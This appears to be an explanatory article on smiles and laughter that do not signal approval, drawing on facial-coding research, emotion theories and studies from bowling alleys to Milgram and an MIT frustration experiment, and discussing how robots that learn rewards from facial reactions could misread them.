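# Smiles and Laughter That Do Not Signal Approval, Including Reactions to Robot Failures

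## What a smile is and how a robot turns it into a reward

People smile and laugh when something pleases them, but also out of embarrassment, nerves, politeness or frustration, or because they find a mistake funny. Other people can usually tell the difference because they know what just happened, but a machine that learns from human faces may not. Suppose a household robot drops a cup while carrying it to the table, and its owner laughs. The robot's camera detects the raised corners of her mouth, its software labels her face "happy", and the robot records a reward for dropping the cup.

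The drop is an undesired action, something a robot or other agent does that the person did not want, whether or not she shows it. Her laugh is a non-approving smile, meaning a smile or laugh that does not express approval of what has just happened. Researchers can count how often such smiles follow such actions, but first they need a definition of a smile.

### Scoring a smile from video

Researchers use the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, to describe a face without guessing at the feeling behind it. FACS divides visible facial movement into action units (AUs), each produced by one muscle or a small group of muscles. According to *Emotional Communication*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, Ekman and Friesen identified 46 units and gave each a number and a name, such as "dimpler" or "cheek puffer". A smile needs AU12,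 in which the zygomatic major muscle pulls the lip corners up towards the cheekbones. Many smiles also involve AU6, in which the orbicularis oculi, the muscle around the eye, raises the cheek and wrinkles the skin at the eye's outer corner.

A smile with both AU12 and AU6 is called a Duchenne smile, after the French anatomist who in 1862 used the contraction around the eyes to tell the smile of enjoyment from other smiles. Ekman (1999), in *Facial expressions*, wrote that nobody else who studied smiling drew this distinction until 1982, and that many social scientists had puzzled over people who smiled when they were not happy. His explanation was that there are several types of smile and only one goes with enjoyment. *Not all smiles are created equal* lists five proposed markers of the enjoyment smile, including contraction of the eye muscle, an equally strong pull on both sides of the mouth,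 and smooth movement. Researchers still disagree about how well AU6 separates pleased smiles from the rest.

Human coders train for many weeks to score action units, and scoring video frame by frame is slow. Software now does much of this work. OpenFace 2.0, a widely used toolkit, takes ordinary video and gives the position of the head and a value for each of a set of action units in every frame. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, ran it on 30-frame-a-second video of people watching a machine at work. They merged neighbouring frames, keeping the highest value of each measure, so that their model could take in a longer stretch of each reaction.

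*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that automated coding matches expert coders more than 90% of the time when the faces are posed, well lit and seen from the front. In a 2017 contest, 38 algorithms trained on a million images scored less controlled pictures with accuracy below 83% and F1 below .65. F1 runs from zero to one and falls when a program misses movements or reports movements that are not there. Those programs are old now, and Barrett and colleagues expected better ones, but a person in a kitchen, half turned away and talking, is closer to the contest pictures than to the posed faces. Even a flawless AU12 score for the owner of the broken cup would not explain why she laughed, because it records only muscle movement.

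### Two accounts of why people smile

The older account, basic emotion theory, treats the face as a readout of felt emotion. Ekman is its best-known modern proponent. According to the theory, an emotion such as happiness triggers a characteristic pattern of facial movement that other people can read. When someone's expression doesn't match their feeling, proponents look for a separate cause, such as a "display rule" (a learned convention about what to show in company) or an effort to hide or feign a feeling. The theory has wide support. Crivelli and Fridlund (2018), who reject it in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, cite a poll of hundreds of prominent emotion researchers in which 80% agreed that certain facial displays are universal expressions of emotion.

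Ekman's account includes several smiles without pleasure. Ekman (1988) defines a false smile as one that a person makes deliberately to convince someone that she feels a positive emotion when she does not. In one type, the "phony" smile, she feels little or nothing. The Paul Ekman Group's website adds a miserable smile, with which a person acknowledges a negative experience, and a contempt smile, which differs from a felt smile mainly in its tightened lip corners.

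On the readout account, the owner's laugh at the dropped cup has a definite inner cause. If she is annoyed but does not want a guest to notice, the smile is false. If she is resigned to another broken cup, it is miserable. In both cases AU6 should be missing, which a good enough camera could in principle detect. But she may simply be amused, and Ekman counts amusement among the positive experiences that people show with the felt smile, alongside relief, contentment and the enjoyment of another person's company. She can enjoy the sight of the falling cup and still want it whole, so a program that read enjoyment from faces without error would still reward the robot for a drop she did not approve of.

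Fridlund (2015), in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, recalls that he began as an adherent of basic emotion theory. He came to hold a rival account, that faces work like animal signals, giving early signs of what the displayer will do next, and that people use them to influence one another. Faces, he told UC Santa Barbara, are "about where we want a social interaction to go". Crivelli and Fridlund compare the two accounts for several displays. They interpret a smile as a move to get the other person to play or affiliate, where basic emotion theory takes it to express happiness. They interpret a pout as a bid for comfort or protection rather than an expression of sadness.

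The main evidence for this social-tool account is that smiling is more closely tied to having an audience than to succeeding. In an observational study that Crivelli and Fridlund cite, bowlers smiled when they turned to face their companions, not when they made a strike. Two field studies of judo fighters had a similar result. According to Barrett and colleagues, 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second produced a Duchenne smile, and contact with an audience predicted those smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

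Defenders of the readout account have objected that people also make faces when nobody is there. Crivelli and Fridlund reply that people who are alone still have an audience in mind, and that they treat pets, crashing computers and vending machines that keep their change as social partners. Experiments partly support this reply, since people sitting alone changed their facial behaviour when they believed that somebody elsewhere was watching the same material. But the reply also makes the theory harder to refute, because a theorist can nearly always suppose an imagined audience.

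On the social-tool account, laughter at a failure needs no special explanation. The owner of the cup may be inviting her guest, or the robot, to take the accident lightly, and her laughter doesn't show whether she wanted the cup dropped. How much she laughs should depend on who is present and on whether she treats the robot as someone to interact with. Crivelli and Fridlund expect displays towards inanimate objects to be briefer and less varied than displays towards people, so a robot that talks and looks at her should draw more smiles than a vacuum cleaner.

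Faces can still be evidence of failure. Crivelli and Fridlund describe a project in which a camera recorded people as they taught a robot the names of objects. The researchers labelled each recording by whether the robot had just got a name right or wrong, rather than by emotion, and they fitted part of the system to each participant's own face. The system then told successes from failures as well as the average human judge did. It learned how a particular person looks when this robot fails at this task, which is much narrower than learning what a smile means.

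The widest test of whether faces reveal emotion is a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues. They asked whether textbook expressions are reliable (people make the face when they have the emotion) and specific (they do not make it otherwise). To assess reliability, they report an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, the expected face appeared in 19% of emotional episodes, and its intensity had a correlation of .32 with measures of the emotion, which they class as weak. They could give no overall figure for specificity, because most studies do not say how often the face appeared when the emotion was absent. A robot that has to guess why someone smiled needs this missing figure most. Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile alone, and that companies selling emotion detection are actually detecting facial movements.

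They quote Keltner and Cordaro, who work in the basic emotion tradition, as granting that no set of muscle actions corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. The two sides disagree about how large the variation is and what causes it. A later study from Barrett's group, described in Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, examined the faces of professional actors. The actors portrayed the same emotion in many different ways, and similar poses did not reliably stand for the same emotion. Actors are a fair test of the stereotypes because they have good reason to use them, but they pose on purpose, so the study has less bearing on spontaneous laughter.

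### From a face to a number

A robot that learns from smiles has to give each one a value, even when its meaning is uncertain. In reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error, that value is the reward, a number the agent receives as it acts. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less. A designer can specify the reward for a board game, but nobody has specified one for keeping a kitchen the way its owner likes it, so the robot must estimate it from what she does. This estimate is called an inferred reward.

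She can tell the machine how it did on purpose, by pressing a button or saying "good" or "bad". This is called evaluative feedback. Or she can simply react, as people do when they scowl at a robot vacuum, and the machine can try to interpret her reaction. Reactions that aren't meant to instruct are called implicit feedback. Cui and colleagues point out that implicit feedback takes no extra effort, because the person produces it anyway. They also expect it to be less informative than deliberate teaching over the same length of time, and perhaps harder to interpret. They note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that a reaction may come some time after the event that caused it, or even before it.

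The standard method for learning from deliberate signals is TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced. A TAMER agent builds a model, written Ĥ(s, a), of the signal its trainer would give if it took action a in situation s. At each step the program does the following:

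- It collects the trainer's signal h since the last step, for instance +1 for a "good" button and −1 for a "bad" one.
- If h is not zero, it subtracts the signal it had predicted from the one it got and adjusts the model a little to shrink the error. If h is zero it changes nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.
- It looks at the new situation and takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

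Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, the agent does not add up future rewards. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already weighed the long-term effects of an action when she judges it, so her signal directly labels what the agent just did. The model only has to rank the actions in the same order as she does, not match her signals exactly. When events come too fast for her to label them one by one, the method spreads the credit over the last few actions.

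If a camera replaces the button and the owner laughs when the robot releases the cup, h is +1. If the model had predicted zero, the error is positive, so the predicted value of letting go rises and the robot is more likely to let go the next time it holds a cup. Knox and Stone found that their agents tried enough different actions even when they always took the one with the highest predicted value. They explained that a good trainer keeps punishing an undesired action until its predicted value drops below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. If the trainer laughs instead of punishing, the value doesn't drop and the agent doesn't switch. Also, because the program skips moments without a signal, a version that scored only smiles would push an action that drew a smile once in twenty times towards the same value as an action that drew one every time, only more slowly. These problems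 are not flaws in TAMER as Knox and Stone designed it, since they assumed signals that track the trainer's judgement.

A reaction mapping is a function that links the face to h by turning a facial reaction into an estimate of reward. An engineer can write the mapping by hand. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) gave their robot car +1 whenever a classifier labelled the user's face "happy" and −1 for anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness. A program can also learn the mapping from data. Cui and colleagues paid observers in proportion to an agent's earnings, so that the observers wanted it to succeed, and trained a neural network to predict the known rewards from the observers' faces. If people laugh at crashes, a learned mapping can pick that up from the data, while a hand-written one keeps whatever value the engineer gave to a happy face.

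### Two questions about one smile

An experimenter can measure how often people smile after an undesired action by making a robot fail and counting how many people smile. A robot that sees a smile needs to know the reverse, how likely it is that its action was undesired. These two probabilities can be very different. For example, most people with flu cough, but most people who cough do not have flu. Barrett and colleagues call reasoning from a facial expression back to its cause reverse inference.

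The likelihood ratio is the probability of a smile after an undesired action divided by the probability of a smile after a desired one. If the ratio is one, people smile equally often after both, and a smile gives the robot no information about which occurred. If it is above one, a smile is evidence of a mistake, and a reward of +1 has the wrong sign. If it is below one, a smile is some evidence of approval. This holds even when people smile after many failures, as long as they smile after a larger share of successes.

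The other quantity is the base rate, the share of all the robot's actions that are undesired. Multiplying the odds before the smile that an action was undesired by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. If the ratio is one, most smiles with a practised robot will follow desired actions, because nearly all its actions are desired. With a new robot that gets most actions wrong, most smiles will follow mistakes, even though the same person smiles just as readily. Learning from faces is therefore riskiest early on, when the robot makes the most mistakes.

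A researcher who makes a robot fail in half of its trials sets the base rate, so the share of smiles that follow failures in her laboratory will not hold in a home where the robot fails once a day. The likelihood ratio has a better chance of carrying over, provided that people smile at staged failures much as they do at real ones. The ratio cannot be calculated from a study that records only failures, because it also depends on how often people smile after successes.

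## Embarrassed, polite and nervous smiles between people

Long before researchers filmed people's reactions to robot failures, psychologists studied why people smile when they are not pleased. They recorded smiles in bowling alleys, in job interviews and in a laboratory where men believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. Few of them also recorded how often people smile when things go well, which is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. But their observations are detailed enough to suggest what each kind of smile does for the person smiling and whether a robot's mistake is likely to cause it.

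### Bowlers, hockey fans and pedestrians

Kraut and Johnston (1979) reported the bowling study that Crivelli and Fridlund cite in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, which covers four field studies. In the first, they observed bowlers' faces over 1,793 balls. The bowlers often smiled while looking at and talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare, the two scores that clear all the pins. In the second, over 166 balls, they found that bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins but often smiled while facing their friends. A bowler learns the score while still facing the pins, so a smile that simply showed pleasure should appear then.

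In one of the other two studies, Kraut and Johnston recorded 3,726 faces at a hockey game. Fans smiled when they were socially involved and also after events that favoured their team. In the other study, of 663 pedestrians, those who were talking were much more likely to smile than those who were not, while good weather made only a slight difference.

In 1980 the American senator William Proxmire mocked the research with a Golden Fleece Award, which he gave to public spending he considered wasteful. Kraut later defended it in *Why Bowlers Smile* as a serious study of evolution. Other primates bare their teeth at members of their own species to signal appeasement and affiliation, and he and Johnston thought human smiles had a similar social use. Kraut also wrote that others had replicated the work several times. The results of the two judo studies are consistent with it.

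A person watching a robot is more like the hockey fan than the bowler, because she wants it to succeed but is not doing the work herself. The fans smiled after good events as well as at one another, so a spectator's smile can be some evidence of a good result. Of the four studies, this one is the most encouraging for learning rewards from faces. But the robot would have to separate smiles about its work from smiles between people. If the owner of the broken cup turns to her guest and grins, she may be continuing their conversation. A program that checks only her lip corners would count that smile, but one that also tracks the direction of her head could exclude it.

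Kraut and Johnston counted balls and faces rather than people, so a few cheerful bowlers may account for many of the smiles. Their totals are large, but they don't show how closely any one person's smiles depend on the score.

### The embarrassed smile

People often smile after their own blunders. Keltner (1995) used five studies in *Signs of Appeasement* to test whether embarrassment has its own display. A chart from the paper, reprinted in Penn State's *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions*, shows the display over about five seconds. The person looks down in the first second and keeps looking down almost to the end. At about two seconds, the eyes shift, the head begins to turn away and a "smile control" starts, which is a movement of the lower face that works against the smile, such as pressing the lips together. The smile appears at about three seconds. The smile control ends a second or so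 later, but the head stays turned for longer.

The lip corners rise in both embarrassment and amusement, so AU12 alone cannot separate the two. AU6, the cheek raise, does not help much either, because the Paul Ekman Group describes the embarrassment smile as a felt, or Duchenne, smile in which the eyes go down or to the side and the chin sometimes lifts briefly. A program that treated every Duchenne smile as approval would therefore misclassify some embarrassed ones. Keltner did find that the full pattern of embarrassment differed from that of amusement. It was associated with people's own reports of embarrassment but not of other emotions, and observers identified it accurately from spontaneous displays.

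*Saving Face for Darwin*, a review of this research, concludes that the embarrassed display appeases other people and repairs relations that have gone wrong. By looking sheepish, a person shows that she knows she has broken a rule and is willing to make up for it. The smile may earn her some leniency. *Smiles and Leniency*, a statistics teaching case by Lane, describes evidence that people judge a possible wrongdoer less harshly if he or she smiles, an effect that Marianne LaFrance and Marvin Hecht tested in 1995. They used one person's face in every condition, so their result might depend partly on that face.

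Human observers can misread embarrassment too. *We Are Sorry They Don't Care* argues that people may mistake it for a lack of interest, because embarrassed and bored people both look away. In Keltner's studies, observers judged displays of embarrassment more accurately, and attributed more emotion to them, when the person was a woman rather than a man, or African American rather than white. A reaction mapping trained on human labels could learn the same bias.

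A robot's failure does not usually embarrass the person watching, since she has done nothing wrong. Embarrassed people report feeling scrutinised and feeling that they have damaged the impression they wanted to make. The owner of the cup might feel this if she had been showing off the robot to her guest, or if she thought she had given it a bad instruction. A customer might feel it too if he has to repeat a command to a voice-operated till while a queue forms behind him. The robot would then see a smile from someone who felt at fault.

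A program could in principle recognise the sequence from OpenFace's measurements, but only if it kept the order of events. The strongest value of each measure over the five seconds would show that the person smiled and turned their head, but not that their eyes dropped first. A face turned away from the camera is also harder to score.

People in some distant places pose embarrassment in similar ways. Penn State describes a 2007 study by Elfenbein and colleagues in which French speakers in Quebec and Gabon posed each of ten emotions from a list of words, in front of a mirror, as if showing it to a friend. Both groups used the same action units for embarrassment, though not for shame. However, people who pose show what they think embarrassment looks like, and they may look different when they are really embarrassed.

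### Politeness under pressure

People also smile at somebody else's bad behaviour, especially when they need something from that person. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) studied this in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* by staging job interviews. Fifty women aged 18 to 39 applied for what they thought was a research assistant job. A man in his early thirties asked each of them 13 ordinary questions and three that differed between two groups. He asked half of the women sexually harassing questions, such as whether people found them desirable. He asked the other half questions that women in an earlier test had rated as equally surprising but not harassing, such as whether people found them morbid.

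A hidden camera filmed the interviews. Two certified coders scored the applicants' action units for six seconds, starting one second before the interviewer finished asking each special question. Afterwards the women rated their moods and learned the true purpose of the interview, and they could withdraw their recordings.

Woodzicka and LaFrance had also asked 197 other women to imagine the harassing interview. Of these, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and far more expected to feel anger (27%) than fear (2%). None of the women who actually faced the questions refused to answer or walked out. More of them felt fear (40%) than anger (16%), and the more afraid a woman was, the less likely she was to confront the interviewer.

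In both the harassed group and the comparison group, all but one woman showed at least one non-Duchenne smile, the kind without raised cheeks. The harassed women smiled this way for longer, averaging 6.37 seconds over the three questions compared with 4.77 seconds for the others. Woodzicka and LaFrance interpret the additional smiling as appeasement. Because the interviewer controlled access to a job, an applicant could smile to show that she would follow his rules until she could leave.

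The evidence that the harassed women smiled for longer is fragile. Woodzicka and LaFrance report a t statistic of 2.02 for the difference, which is just statistically significant. The means and standard deviations in their table give a value of about 1.7, which would not be significant. The women also varied a great deal, so some who heard the harmless questions smiled for longer than some who were harassed.

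The comparison group in this experiment makes it possible to calculate rough likelihood ratios. Non-Duchenne smiles appeared on the faces of 96% of the women in both groups, a ratio of one. Duchenne smiles appeared on 65% of the harassed women and 70% of the others, a ratio of about 0.93. On these figures, a machine that detected either kind of smile would learn almost nothing about whether the question was welcome. However, the counting method pushes the ratios towards one, because each woman had three chances to smile and nearly everyone smiles at least once in a job interview. Counting smiles separately for each question might have shown a larger difference between the groups.

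Misreading such smiles may harm the person smiling. Woodzicka and LaFrance point out that courts have often taken a victim's failure to object as a sign that the behaviour was not entirely unwelcome. There is also evidence that men, in particular, take women's smiles at face value. In a study of how well people tell smile types apart, men recognised fewer false smiles on women's faces than women did, and they overestimated how many were genuine.

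A household robot can't offer its owner a job, so the owner has little reason to appease it. People could still smile politely at its failures out of consideration for others. A volunteer in a laboratory may not want to offend the engineer who built the robot, and an employee may not want to criticise a machine that her manager has just bought. People might also smile politely at the robot itself if it has a face. The Paul Ekman Group describes a "qualifier" smile, which a person uses to soften criticism or bad news and which often traps the recipient into smiling back. If a robot smiled as it apologised for the cup, its owner might return the smile out of habit.

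### Nervous laughter and smiling through distress

The best-known case of laughter in a distressing situation comes from *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963). Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what they believed was a study of memory. An experimenter told each man to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock after every wrong answer, raising the shock by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The learner was an accomplice who received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts.

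Many of the men in Milgram's experiment sweated, trembled, stuttered and groaned. Fourteen of them (35%) showed what Milgram called definite signs of nervous laughter and smiling. Three had uncontrollable fits of laughter, and a 46-year-old encyclopedia salesman's fit was so violent that the experimenter had to stop the session. In interviews afterwards, the men insisted that they were not sadists and that their laughter did not mean they enjoyed hurting the learner.

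Milgram did not set out to measure laughter, and he wrote that it had yet to be explained. He taped most of the sessions, took occasional photographs through one-way mirrors and kept notes on unusual behaviour. Nobody scored the faces, so the observers could easily have missed brief smiles. The 14 men who laughed are evidence that strain can make people laugh. But Milgram had no comparison group that asked the same questions without giving shocks, so his study does not show how much more often strained people laugh than relaxed ones.

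Later research complicates Milgram's interpretation. He reported that, with few exceptions, the men believed the shocks were real, and on average they rated the last few at 13.42 on a 14-point scale of pain. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, participants who fully believed that they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than participants who did not. Some participants evidently had doubts, and they may have laughed because the scene struck them as absurd. Murata analyzed belief and shock levels but not laughter, so his analysis cannot show how many of the 14 laughed for that reason.

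Ansfield (2007), in *Smiling When Distressed*, filmed 80 men and 80 women as they watched distressing, amusing or neutral videos, alone or in company. During the distressing videos, people smiled most in the conditions where they reported the greatest distress. Men reported more distress than women and smiled more, particularly in company and during the most intense scenes. People who smiled more tended to feel worse while watching and better afterward.

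Ansfield takes this as evidence that a smile comforts the person who makes it. Jarrett (2007), in *Why, when we're distressed, do we sometimes smile?*, weighs that explanation against the idea that people smile to look tough or to hide their disgust. The extra smiling in company seems to support the idea that people were hiding their disgust. Ansfield replies that people dislike revealing their feelings, so company made the videos more distressing and increased the need for comfort. He adds that a second group of participants, who watched the recordings, found the distressed smilers less likeable and their behaviour less appropriate, so if the smiles were meant to make a good impression, they didn't work.

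People often try to make a good impression and fail, which weakens that reply. Nobody told participants whether to smile, so those who smiled may have recovered faster for some other reason. The ratings do suggest that a smile brings only limited leniency. Observers may forgive someone who smiles at her own small lapse but still dislike someone who smiles at a horrible scene.

Ansfield's explanation depends less on another person being present than the others in this section do. If smiling soothes the person who smiles, a frightening machine could make someone smile even when they are alone. A dropped cup is probably too mild to cause this, but a robot that knocked a pan of boiling water off the stove might. A program that scored smiles by their strength could then give its highest reward to the robot's most alarming mistake. Asking people about their mood at the end of a session would not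 reliably reveal the scoring error, because people who smiled more in Ansfield's study felt better afterwards.

### Laughter in conversation

Most laughter happens in ordinary talk, and little of it follows a joke. The psychologist Robert Provine listened in on pairs of people in public places and recorded 1,200 instances of laughter. Only 10% to 15% of the remarks before a laugh were even slightly humorous. A typical remark was "I've got to go now." Speakers laughed 46% more than their listeners. In an earlier study by Provine, students' diaries showed that they laughed 30 times as often in company as alone.

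Provine started with laughs and recorded the remarks that came before them, which suits a robot that has to work out what caused a laugh. This is only half of what the robot needs, because he did not record the remarks that nobody laughed at. If, for example, two in every hundred remarks are funny overall, and one in eight of the remarks before a laugh is funny, then a laugh multiplies the odds that a remark was funny by about seven, even though most laughs follow unfunny remarks. Being funny is also different from being welcome. A friend who says that she is leaving may draw a laugh and still disappoint her host.

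Provine found that speakers usually laugh before or after a complete statement or question and rarely in the middle of a phrase. If someone tells a robot to put the cup on the shelf and laughs at the end of her sentence, she isn't reacting to anything the robot has done. A TAMER agent that mistook her laugh for a training signal would credit it to the robot's most recent actions.

She could not easily fix this by controlling her laughter. When Provine asked people to laugh, about half said they could not, and those who tried took 2.1 seconds to start, compared with 0.9 seconds to say "ha ha". It is much easier to decide when to press a reward button than when to laugh.

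The primatologist Jan van Hooff argued that human laughter, like the play face of other primates, marks whatever it accompanies as not serious. This would explain the laughter at both the dull remarks and the dropped cup. On this account, the owner who laughs when the robot breaks a cup may consider it a small loss, in which case the right reward is slightly negative. She might not laugh if the robot broke an heirloom.

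Who laughs also depends on rank. Studies of doctors and patients by Coser, West and Haakana found that patients laughed more often, largely because they nearly always joined in when the doctor laughed, while doctors seldom joined in when patients did. Evidence that disagreement makes people laugh is mixed. White and Reavis found in 1981 that school principals and teachers laughed more when they disagreed more sharply about the teacher's role, which they attributed to anxiety. More recently, researchers at a small Australian university recorded 55 pairs of students and staff discussing difficult life decisions, and neither disagreement nor friendship reliably affected how much they laughed. But the disagreements were probably mild, because nothing was at stake and each pair had to reach a joint answer.

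### Sorting smiles by what they do

Paula Niedenthal, Magdalena Rychlowska and their colleagues propose classifying smiles by social function rather than as true or false. A reward smile encourages somebody's behaviour, an affiliative smile builds or keeps a bond, and a dominance smile asserts higher status. Of the three, only the reward smile is positive feedback for a learning robot.

To find out what each type of smile looks like, the researchers showed participants thousands of computer-generated expressions, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each expression combined a random set of facial movements with some degree of AU12. Participants said whether they saw a reward, affiliative or dominance smile, or no smile, and the researchers calculated which movements went with each answer. Reward smiles were symmetrical, with raised eyebrows. Affiliative smiles included pressed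 lips, and dominance smiles were lopsided, with a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip. When the researchers showed these smiles to two new groups, people recognised the types and drew different social messages from them. A statistical classifier also separated the three types well.

This is good evidence that people share expectations about three kinds of smile, but weaker evidence that they make those three kinds. Participants had to choose from categories the researchers supplied, so the experiment could not have discovered a separate embarrassed or nervous smile. The pressed lips of the affiliative smile also look much like the smile control in Keltner's embarrassment display, so the two could be hard to tell apart in a single frame. Other researchers have found that spontaneous smiles vary in form, and that the features that make a smile look genuine differ between cultures.

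Adrienne Wood and Niedenthal extended the scheme to laughter. In research at Wisconsin, listeners' judgements of a laugh's purpose followed patterns in its sound, and a computer model could estimate those judgements from the sound alone. A further study recorded pairs of people laughing in three situations chosen to match the three functions, and found that the laughs differed between them. This is a better test than generated faces because the laughs came from real interactions. An article for general readers from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) still lists two questions as open: whether a polite laugh can serve the same purpose as a polite smile, and whether people can tease as well with a smile as with a laugh.

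If the scheme holds up, a robot could count reward smiles as approval and treat affiliative and dominance smiles differently. After the robot drops a cup, an affiliative smile might mean that the owner doesn't hold the accident against the robot, and a dominance smile might mean that she finds it ridiculous. But this scheme, like Ekman's, doesn't separate amusement from approval, since an owner who enjoys the accident might also show a reward smile.

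### When the other party is a machine

Most of these explanations assume that the person smiling has somebody to smile at. In his review of experiments on audiences, Fridlund (1991) singled out eye contact as a strong influence on people's facial expressions when they bowl, watch hockey, taste and smell things, or answer an interviewer's questions during a film. If a robot gets more smiles because it looks at its owner, it should get them after both its successes and its failures. Making a robot more sociable could therefore give it more smiles to learn from without making any of them more informative.

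Smiles and laughter can still be partly social when a person is alone with a machine. Provine, like Fridlund, accepts that imagined company can stand in for real company, and he counts television and radio as substitutes too. He found that laughter almost disappeared only when people had none of these. Live Science's *Frustrated?* reports that people smiled at uncooperative computers in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a robot experiment, the most likely audience is an experimenter whom the participant can see.

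An experimenter could test these explanations by varying separately whether people have company and how serious the robot's failure is. If people smile at failures mainly to appease others or to share the moment, a friend in the room should increase smiling even when the robot only mispronounces a word. If they smile mainly to comfort themselves, smiling should increase with the danger, and a person alone with a runaway robot should smile more than one chatting with a friend about a spilled drink. The experimenter would also have to film people's reactions to the robot's successes under the same conditions, since company may increase smiling after successes just as much.

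## A web form built to frustrate: smiles during frustration

The uncooperative computer in the MIT experiment ran a web form that the researchers had designed to fail. Hoque and Picard (2011) published the first results in *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*, and Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) published a longer analysis in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*. They wanted software that could recognise a frustrated or delighted user. Most researchers trained such software on people who were acting, so the MIT group filmed some people acting and others who were really frustrated, and compared the two.

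### Acted and real frustration

The actors were 15 employees of a large company, ten men and five women aged 25 to 40. Each sat alone in front of a picture of a character named Sam, read Sam's questions on the screen, and answered aloud while a webcam recorded. Sam asked them to describe one of their most frustrating experiences and then one of their most delightful, and encouraged them to show the feeling in their faces and voices.

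The second group was 27 graduate students, 22 of them men, who thought they were testing how easy a web form was to use. Each student first answered two simple questions to the camera. The researchers kept only the second answer as a sample of a neutral face, because people in a pilot study had often laughed out of embarrassment when they first faced the camera.

The students then had to fill in a form with ten biographical questions and a large timer in the middle of the screen. The researchers included a message with an invented statistic, that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. The form rejected the first attempt because of the date and time format, which it had not explained, and the second because the "About Me" answer was shorter than 500 characters. The researchers had disabled the right mouse button and the control key so that students could not copy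 answers between attempts. After the third attempt, the form required students to type the distorted text of a CAPTCHA. The researchers had chosen nearly illegible ones, and the form rejected every answer. Finally, it instructed the students to look at the camera and explain why, unlike most participants, they had not finished in two minutes.

To change the mood, the computer played a YouTube video of a baby laughing uncontrollably and asked for a funny story from the student's past. Afterwards the students rated their frustration and delight from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped the recordings of three students who had guessed that the form was meant to annoy them, which left 24 clips of frustration. Four students could not think of a funny story and two were still too frustrated to tell one, which left 21 clips of delight.

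Close to 90% of the actors (13 or 14 of 15) did not smile while they showed frustration, but close to 90% of the students (21 or 22 of 24) smiled although they reported being frustrated. Neither paper gives the students' average ratings or specifies how strong a smile had to be to count.

The researchers also trained five standard programs to sort the clips into frustration, delight and neutral, using measurements of the face and voice averaged over each clip. The programs' mean accuracy was 82% on the acted clips and 42% on the real ones, where always answering "neutral" would have scored 38%. Hoque and Picard suggest that actors produce textbook faces, unlike people who are really frustrated. A reaction mapping trained on acted frustration would therefore associate frustration with few smiles and misread most of the students.

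The two groups differed in more than sincerity. The actors were recalling an old annoyance, while the students had just failed at something and had to explain it. The groups also came from different workplaces. Hoque and Picard consider whether MIT students are unusually good at smiling through setbacks, but point out that the actors were accomplished researchers who should be just as practised.

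### Filling in the form or talking to the camera

The 90% comes from clips in which the students spoke to the camera, which lasted a little over 30 seconds on average. Both abstracts say the students smiled "during the frustrating interaction", which makes it sound as if they were smiling at the form. Speaking to a camera is a much more social act than typing. The question also blamed the students for being slow, so some may have smiled from embarrassment, as Keltner's participants did after their blunders. Some began with a big smile and then hardly smiled again, which looks more like a greeting than a reaction to the form. If one smile anywhere in the clip was enough to count, a greeting would have put a student among the 90%.

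The researchers' explanations are mostly social too. The students may have been polite because they were talking to MIT colleagues, although each was alone in the room. They may have been complaining to an imaginary listener, as Fridlund's account would predict. Or they may have smiled to make themselves feel better, which is close to what Ansfield proposed for people watching distressing films.

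Some students did smile while filling in the form, and the researchers extracted 20 such smiles from a separate set of silent recordings. But they do not report how many students smiled or how much of the time, and many students had moved out of the camera's view. Robot researchers have since cited the finding to explain why people smile at a machine's errors. This explanation fits best when the person is talking to the robot.

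A study of pain is better evidence that discomfort can make people smile when they are alone. In *Smiling in Pain*, researchers applied painful and harmless heat to people's skin, with each person alone, with their partner or with an experimenter. AU12 was stronger during the painful heat, and this increase was reliable both with the partner and alone. People smiled most with their partner and less with the experimenter. Smiles appeared in only 19% of the painful trials, compared with 90% in the MIT clips.

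The pain study compares each person's smiles under pain with the same person's smiles without it. The closest equivalent in the MIT study is the clips of delight. Almost all the students showed AU12 whether they were frustrated or delighted, so the likelihood ratio for smiling at all was close to one. Whether someone smiled would therefore give a robot little help in telling the two states apart, although the count is as coarse as it was for the job applicants.

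### Telling smiles apart by their timing

Hoque and colleagues then tested whether the way a smile changed over time could distinguish frustration from delight, since the mere presence of a smile did not. The silent recordings gave them 20 smiles from people filling in the form and 14 from people watching the baby. Software scored the smile in every frame from 0 to 100, based on the muscles around the mouth and eyes. The delighted smiles lasted 13.8 seconds on average, with a mean score of 76. The frustrated smiles lasted 7.5 seconds on average, with a mean score of 47, though they varied a great deal.

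The researchers cut each smile into one-second pieces and calculated four numbers for each piece:

- the average score;
- how fast the score was rising or falling;
- the highest score, as a fraction of the highest in the whole smile;
- the share of frames that scored above the smile's overall average.

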